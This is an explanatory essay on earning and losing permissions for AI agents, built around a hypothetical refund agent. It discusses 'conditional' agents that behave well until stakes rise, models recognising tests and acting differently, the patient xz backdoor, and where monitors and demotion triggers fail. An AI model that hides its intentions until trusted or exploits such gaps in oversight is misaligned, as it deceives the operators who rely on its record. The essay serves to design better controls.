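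Suppose a sound agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, and the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is conditional. A sound agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A conditional agent does so with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is conditional after 1,000 clean tasks is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.37) ≈ 2.7%

The clean record raises the probability that the agent is conditional, because a conditional agent was more likely than a sound one to produce it. After about 4,600 clean tasks, that probability rises from 1% to 50%. If conditional agents make small mistakes as often as sound ones, it stays at 1%. The low-tier record can lower the probability only if conditional agents fail at that tier more often than sound ones.

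A clean record is still evidence against ordinary carelessness. Suppose the shop initially estimates an 80% chance that the agent is sound, a 19% chance that it is careless and fails once in 100 tasks, and a 1% chance that it is conditional.

| Clean tasks | Sound | Careless | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 97.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 96.7% | Almost 0% | 3.3% |
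| 3,000 | 79.9% | Almost 0% | 20.1% |

The first few hundred clean tasks nearly rule out carelessness. Further clean tasks lower the shop's confidence in the agent, and by task 3,000 it is back to its starting level. The later rows depend on the assumption that a sound agent fails once in 1,000 tasks. If some sound agents never fail, a long clean record is less suspicious, but the shop still can't use it to tell those agents from conditional ones.

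The right starting figure for an AI agent is unknown. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. However, recent work shows that in controlled settings, frontier models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

### Does starting small expose a bad partner?

Economists have studied the same problem between people. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The partner benefits from building a reputation through useful service, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) summarises one of Sobel's models, in which a lender chooses the size of each loan and a borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests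 the money or defaults. In equilibrium, the loans grow gradually.

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who set the stakes together, each unsure of the other's intentions. In the most efficient equilibria, they start small and raise the stakes over time. Good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however suspicious they were at first. The quick separation depends on commitment, and it is slower under a strong condition that allows for renegotiation.

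Whether starting small exposes a bad partner depends on how fast the stakes rise. In Hua and Watson's model, one side chooses the stakes in each period, and the other side cooperates or betrays. Simplified slightly, cooperation at stakes α earns the second side α for that period. Betrayal earns αx and ends the relationship, and money in the next period is worth δ times as much as money now. A partner who would betray eventually prefers to do it now instead of next period if

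αx ≥ α + δα′x

where α′ is the next period's stakes. Rearranged, the condition is

α′ / α ≤ (x − 1) / (δx)

So if the stakes grow more slowly than this, a bad partner has no reason to wait.

For example, a contractor might settle refunds for the shop up to a limit, earn a monthly fee equal to that limit, and be able to steal 20 times the limit before anyone noticed (x = 20). If next month's money is worth 90% of this month's, the honest income is worth only ten times the limit, so this contractor will steal sooner or later. The formula gives 19/18, or growth of about 5.6% a month. If the shop raises the limit more slowly than that, the contractor steals while the limit is near $100, and the shop loses about $2,000. But raising the limit from $100 to $2,000 at that pace takes more than four and a half years.

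Now suppose the limit jumps from $100 to $2,000 in one promotion. The contractor can steal $2,000 today or $40,000 after the promotion, and waiting is more profitable even if the promotion is 34 months away. In this case, starting small only delays the loss. The published schemes for AI agents mostly use a few large steps, so they resemble the jump more than the slow rise. A shop that planned a slow rise but sped it up after several good months would create the same incentive to wait.

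The comparison with AI agents has limits. The contractor wants money and prefers it early. An agent that gained nothing from honest work and hardly cared about delay would wait for almost any increase in the stakes, so even a very slow rise might not expose it. An agent with a fault that only large sums trigger doesn't choose when to misbehave, and small stakes would never reveal the fault.

### Two years of good patches

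A software attack in 2024 shows how long someone may be willing to wait. xz is a data-compression library that many Linux systems include, and its maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened:

- On 29 October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change. More followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect.
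- From April 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project.
- By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan built a release for the first time.
- On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that let an attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in.
- On 29 March 2024, the developer Andres Freund disclosed it publicly.

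Almost 28 months passed between the first change and the backdoor. Bara's framework has the longest minimum wait of the AI schemes described earlier, and its 32 weeks are about a quarter of that time. A longer record of good changes would not have helped Collin, because a sincere contributor and a patient attacker would both have produced one.

The attack also combined several of the weaknesses above. The complaints pressured the person who decided on the promotion. Jia Tan hid the malicious code among binary test files, which reviewers were unlikely to read closely. And sending changes for someone else to approve had not tested what Jia Tan would do with the power to publish releases.

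### Controls that don't depend on trust

A record can't rule out a conditional agent, so the shop should limit the loss such an agent could cause. With a gain of $1,000 and a 1% chance that the agent is harmful, the earlier formula justifies a promotion only if the possible loss is below $99,000. At a 2.7% chance, that limit falls to about $36,000.

A limit on each refund doesn't cap the total loss, because an agent can pay many small refunds. Suppose the payment software also stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $4,000, and each week someone compares every payment with the courier's records. A conditional agent could then pay out at most $28,000 before the check, which is below the acceptable loss. This holds only if the check exposes the problem and the agent can't change the software.

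The same kind of control could have helped with xz. Jia Tan's release archive contained a malicious build file that was absent from the public source code. An automatic comparison of the two would have found the difference regardless of who built the release. But xz release archives normally contained other extra files, so the difference alone wasn't suspicious, and someone would still have had to read the file.

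Ceilings also leave work for people. If refunds above the limit always need approval, an employee may approve hundreds of honest ones before a harmful one arrives, so the shop should keep planting errors among the large claims, even after years without a problem.

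## What happens to earned permissions when the system changes or fails?

Suppose the refund agent has issued 3,000 small refunds alone without an error, and the shop then switches it to a newer model. The new model issued none of those refunds, so the shop has to decide how many of them should still count toward the agent's permissions.

### What the record belongs to

It makes more sense to attach the record to the agent's whole configuration than to the model alone. The configuration consists of the model, its instructions, tools and memory, and the harness, which is the program that connects them. A record attached only to the model would survive a rewrite of the agent's instructions, even one that tells the agent to stop asking for tracking numbers.

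But some agents change their configuration every day. In the Digital Apprentice scheme, human corrections go into a memory that steers the agent's later work within hours, while the model stays the same. If every correction restarted the agent's record, the agent would never build up a record. Shajari suggests stating in advance what kinds of change a piece of evidence covers. A test of the refund agent could cover "this model and these tools, with routine additions to memory", and the result would then lapse only when something else changed.

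Weber and Taneja keep a separate record for each skill, so a change that affects one skill doesn't have to reset the others. The operator has a record too. If the shop's employees have learned to spot and reverse wrong refunds, they keep that ability when the model changes, although the new model may make mistakes they haven't seen before.

The table applies this to three changes.

| Change | What the old record still supports | What needs new evidence |
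|---|---|---|
| **A new model** | The payment limits work, and staff can reverse a wrong refund | How often the agent decides wrongly, and on which claims |
| **A new tool that cancels orders** | Ordinary refunds, if the tool doesn't affect how the agent handles them | Whether the agent cancels the right orders |
| **A new policy that accepts claims for 60 days instead of 30** | Claims made within 30 days | Later claims, and any fraud that the longer period attracts |

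The shop can separate these cases only if its log has enough detail. Salako and Muhammad describe a log for automated vehicles that stores the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions with each decision. An assessor can then select, for example, only the decisions that one version made in dry daylight at junctions with traffic lights. A shop that logged only "3,000 refunds, no errors" couldn't pick out the claims that resemble its new ones.

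A new policy can also change what counts as a correct answer. If the agent refused 200 claims on day 45, those refusals were right under the old policy but would be wrong under the new one. A sudden rise in corrections might mean that the standard has changed, not the agent. Weber and Taneja choose a response that fits the cause. If the agent has got worse, they go back to an earlier version and review its work more often. If the standard has changed, they revise the scoring criteria and rescore the old work. If the professional whom the agent imitates has started working differently, the agent needs new examples to learn from.

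### Full reset, no reset or partial credit

Under a full reset, any change to the configuration sends the agent back to the lowest tier. This is simple and safe, but slow. Moving from the lowest tier of the Agentic Trust Framework to the highest takes at least 14 weeks, while Epoch AI found in 2026 that the median time between changes in the leading AI model was about seven weeks. If the shop adopted each new leader, a typical agent would spend two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and one as a Senior before the next reset. It would reach Principal only if one model stayed in the lead for at least 14 weeks.

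That comparison doesn't show that the framework is too slow to use, because a deployed model keeps working after another model takes the lead, and the new leader may come from a company the shop doesn't buy from. The shop could keep its model for a year if the supplier keeps offering it. But a full reset gives the shop a reason to put off upgrades, including ones that would fix known faults.

Without a reset, the new version keeps every permission the old one earned. If the new model gets 2% of refunds wrong, the shop will issue about 24 wrong refunds in the first month.

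Partial credit falls between the two. Shajari describes three responses to a change in an agent, which a company can combine:

- The agent loses selected permissions until it has new evidence. For example, it goes back to drafting or to a simulated environment.
- The agent keeps only the permissions whose evidence still applies.
- The agent keeps its permissions because the old evidence explicitly covers the changed version, and the company's policy still accepts that evidence.

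The shop can also make a reset less disruptive by having the old agent keep issuing refunds while the new one drafts decisions on the same claims. The shop switches over once the new agent has earned the tier. Shajari describes a similar safeguard for agents that learn on the job, in which a changed version can't affect anything outside a restricted area until the system has determined what that version may do. Running both versions takes extra computing and time to compare results, but customers don't have to wait while the new agent builds its record.

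### How much is an old run worth?

Giving partial credit requires calculating how much the earlier evidence should count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this for an automated vehicle that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, as in the earlier vehicle examples.

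The assessor wants to show that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer driving scenarios, and starts with these beliefs:

- For each season, 80% confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios.
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, meaning that the failure rate in summer is no higher.

The second belief connects the two seasons. The example supports it with the share of scenarios that are hazardous (14% in winter and 9% in summer), but choosing 90% on that basis is a judgement.

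After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% with no winter runs and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that those 1,000 winter runs are equivalent to about 120 summer runs, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer run. At the refund agent's pace, 25 days of old work would replace three days of new work.

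These figures are best taken as approximate. With no winter runs, the problem reduces to the single-setting formula given earlier for conservative Bayesian inference, which gives 82.7%, not 84.4%. The paper leaves out its proof, so the source of the difference isn't clear.

Old runs also add less and less. A simpler version of the problem shows why. Suppose the assessor sees three possibilities:

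| Possibility | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is reliable in both seasons | 80% |
| The vehicle is unreliable in both seasons | 10% |
| The vehicle is reliable in winter but not in summer | 10% |

A long clean winter all but rules out the second possibility. It can't separate the first from the third, because both predict a clean winter. However many winter runs the assessor collects, confidence that the vehicle is reliable in summer can't rise above

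80 / (80 + 10) ≈ 89%

Only summer runs can raise the probability that the agent is reliable above that limit. If "reliable" means one failure in 10,000 runs and "unreliable" means one in 1,000, then 200 clean summer runs raise that probability to about 90.5%.

### If the new setting is worse

The method is conservative only if the assessor's beliefs are sound. If the new setting is in fact worse, the old runs add unwarranted confidence, and the old record contains no sign of the problem.

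Suppose the shop normally requires 150 error-free refunds under its 60-day policy, but it counts 1,000 old refunds as 120 of them and tries only 30 new ones. The longer period attracts fraud, and the agent now gets 2% of claims wrong. This is when the shop most needs new tests, but the 30 new refunds have only a 45% chance of including an error, compared with 95% for the full 150.

The "no worse" belief is also better supported when conditions get easier than when they get harder. If an agent has coped with the Christmas returns, that is useful evidence that it will cope in February, but a good February is little evidence about Christmas.

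Model upgrades are harder still. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the vehicle doesn't change and leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite related studies of vehicles that have changed, where the assessor assumes the change is an improvement. That assumption is hard to defend for every type of claim a language model assesses, because the new model may be more accurate on average and still accept forged courier letters that the old one rejected. The shop could give credit separately for each type of claim, and none for fraud until it has tested the new model on forgeries.

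### Permission that lapses when the agent hasn't changed

Evidence can also stop applying because the world has changed. In Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, the permission system checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid, meaning authentic and not expired, and whether it applies to the present situation. For example, a test from a calm market remains valid during a crash but no longer applies. When the evidence behind a permission stops applying, the system reassesses what the agent may do.

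Shajari's main test concerns a trading agent whose owner has set a ceiling of $30,000 per order. Under the current evidence, the agent may place live orders of up to $10,000 without approval. The market then moves into a state that the agent's evaluation didn't cover. The model, instructions, tools and credentials stay the same, but the limit falls to $1,000 and the agent loses live trading. It can only propose orders in a simulated account, and a person must approve them. When the market returns to normal, the old evidence applies again and the agent regains its earlier permissions.

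Three other tests fill in the picture:

- Two owners with the same evidence can reach different results. After the same kind of change, a cautious policy allowed no live trading, while a more tolerant one let the agent keep trading live up to $5,000.
- Irrelevant changes have no effect. When someone changed the colour theme of the dashboard, the agent's authority stayed as it was.
- Old approvals don't outlive the permission behind them. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority, and it blocked an order approved under version 1 once version 2 was in force.

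The last of these would matter to the shop too. If the refund limit drops from $100 to $20 while an approved $80 refund is queued, the payment software should reject the refund and request a new decision.

The shop could write its rule in advance. Suppose disputed deliveries made up at most 5% of claims while the agent was building its record. If they reach 15% in December, small refunds need approval again, and in January the agent regains its permission without re-earning it.

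The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent harm. The broker was simulated, and the tests fed each change straight into the system, so they don't measure how often a monitor would miss a market shift or how late it would detect one. Until the system registers a change, the agent keeps its old authority. The system responds only to assumptions that somebody has listed. If nobody wrote down that the evidence depended on the share of disputed deliveries, the system would treat December like any other month. Shajari designed the framework, the software and the scenarios, and has patent applications pending in the area, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The tests cover only the loss and recovery of permissions, not a first promotion.

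### What should trigger a demotion?

In its post on the Agentic Trust Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance says that any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent, a rule it states only for Principals. It also calls for a general fallback to a lower level when problems occur, a "circuit breaker" that halts an agent after repeated failures, and a manual kill switch that works in under a second. The post doesn't define "significant" or specify how far the agent falls, how it regains its level, or whether a new model resets its record, but it refers readers to a separate specification for the full criteria. If the ordinary promotion gates apply to demoted agents, a Principal demoted to Senior needs at least eight weeks to return, and one demoted to Intern needs at least 14.

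Other schemes use measurements to decide when to demote. Weber and Taneja demote a skill when its correction rate passes a limit, or when the system is too uncertain about inputs unlike those it has seen. AWS demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below a floor, or if the system detects an injection, an attempt to slip instructions to the agent inside the material it reads.

An IETF draft called Progressive Trust uses an agent's history to produce recommendations, and a person decides whether to raise or reduce the agent's authority. (The IETF develops internet standards, but a draft is only a proposal.) Leaving the decision to a person is reasonable for a slow decline, but during a fast failure the agent would keep its permissions until somebody read the recommendation, so the shop would also need an automatic stop.

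Measured triggers respond more slowly after a promotion because fewer of the agent's actions are reviewed. While an employee approves every refund, the shop collects 200 reviewed cases in five days. Once the agent works alone and she checks one refund in ten, that takes 50 days. If the agent's error rate has jumped to 10%, it will issue about 200 wrong refunds in that time. The shop therefore needs triggers that don't wait for 200 reviews, such as a double payment, a spike in disputes or a breach of the daily limit.

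Shajari warns that an attacker could also exploit automatic triggers by repeatedly producing bad-looking evidence to keep an agent demoted. For instance, someone could file dozens of false complaints and force the shop's staff to approve every refund by hand. Shajari proposes acting at once on a confirmed failure of the system's integrity but seeking corroboration for ambiguous signs.

### How far should the agent fall?

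The permissions an agent loses after a failure should depend on the fault. If the agent pays twice because the payment service responds slowly, the shop can take away the payment command and let the agent keep drafting. If it accepts a forged courier letter, the shop can require an employee to approve every claim that relies on a courier letter while the agent settles the rest. If it exposes customers' bank details, the shop should stop it entirely, because the same fault could affect any task. Shajari lists similar partial responses, such as lowering money limits, requiring approval, clearing the agent's working context, or ending only the affected task.

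A partial demotion is safe only if the shop knows what caused the failure. Until then, it can't tell which permissions the fault affects, so it makes sense to withdraw more permissions at first and return some after the investigation.

### Stopping an agent from bouncing between tiers

If the same threshold is used for promotion and demotion, a reliable agent will repeatedly lose its tier by chance. Suppose the shop requires a correction rate of 4% or less in a window of 200 refunds and demotes the agent whenever the rate is higher. An agent with a true rate of 3% will exceed 4% in about 15% of windows. If every refund is reviewed and each window takes five days, the agent would be demoted about once a month.

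A gap between the two limits fixes most of this. If the shop demotes only above 6%, the same agent fails 0.8% of windows, or about one every 21 months. An agent whose true rate has risen to 10% still has a 97% chance of failing the first full window.

Some published schemes set the score for demotion below the score for promotion. AWS demotes an agent only when its score falls to the bottom of its tier, 5 points below the score it needed to enter. Accuracy is only a quarter of the score, so an agent with full marks on everything else can enter the top tier with 84% accuracy and stay there until its accuracy falls to about 64%. The separate safety floor may catch the decline sooner.

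Agent Control Plane's *agent graduation ladder*, a policy template for software agents, has the opposite problem. It judges an agent on its last 50 graded requests, and the agent loses a tier only when its accuracy falls 2 percentage points below the tier's minimum, a margin of one request. An agent whose true accuracy sits at the 70% minimum for the "Advisor" tier will often score three requests above or below its average by chance, so this margin won't stop it from repeatedly losing and regaining the tier.

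Another remedy is a cool-down period, which keeps a demoted agent at the lower tier for a minimum time, say 30 days, whatever its score. Shajari mentions both methods and adds that neither should delay a protective response to a confirmed critical failure. A cool-down should therefore delay only promotions.

### The route back

Time alone is a poor reason to restore a permission, because the fault may still be there when the cool-down ends. The Agentic Trust Framework requires a verified fix, which is a better starting point. If the shop finds that a broken courier link caused the errors, it can repair the link, replay the failed claims and restore the permission quickly. If it changes the agent's instructions, the clean runs from before the failure are weak evidence about the new configuration. If nobody can explain the failure, the old record is much less useful as evidence, because the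 fault was probably there all along and the record showed no sign of it.

Weber and Taneja's scheme requires a demoted agent to meet the promotion formula again, but the formula's improvement condition is a weak test after a failure. An agent that had a terrible window will pass it three windows later almost regardless of how it performs. If its rate jumped from 2% to 8% and then settled at 3%, the formula would count that as an improvement, although the agent is worse than before it failed. Re-promotion therefore has to depend mainly on the fixed limit, and the shop could also require a returning agent to get back to its rate before the failure.

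OpenAI described a staged return in July 2026. It had paused internal use of a long-horizon model (one meant to work on extended tasks) and later restored limited access with added monitoring. In a graduated scheme's terms, the model dropped to the lowest tier and came back to a lower tier than the one it had left. The added monitoring gives the company a better chance of stopping a repeat of the problem and produces the evidence needed to decide whether to widen access again. The shop could likewise let the agent return with a $20 limit while an employee checks every payment the same day. The OpenAI example is one company's account of its own decision, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence that the method works.

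### Does strict demotion discourage reporting?

Suppose an employee notices that the agent has sent $30 to the wrong customer. If she reports the error, the agent goes back to needing approval for a month, which by the earlier estimate means 40 hours of extra work for her team. If she quietly corrects the payment, it takes five minutes, but the error will be missing from the record used for the next promotion decision.

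The blogger shyanming argues in *Earned, Not Configured* that a graduated scheme gives people a reason to want a full record, because the record is their case for faster work. That is true of successes, but shyanming also wants trust to fall automatically and faster than it rose, which gives the same people a reason to leave failures out. The pressure to omit them is greatest when a manager's targets depend on how many tasks the agent does alone.

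To reduce the problem, the shop can count a small reported error toward the agent's error rate and reserve immediate demotion for serious incidents. It can also withdraw only the permission involved, so that the team loses less by reporting, and treat concealed incidents more severely than reported ones. But the automatic drop should stay for serious failures, even if some go unreported as a result, because an agent that is leaking bank details can do more harm in an hour than requiring approvals would do in a month.

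The most reliable protection is to base some triggers on sources the team doesn't control, such as bank disputes and the courier's records. Comparing these with employees' reports also helps show whether people are still reporting errors. The schemes include no data on how strict rules affect reporting, but a shop could collect its own. If reported errors fall by half after the shop tightens its demotion rule, while bank disputes stay level, employees have probably stopped reporting some errors.
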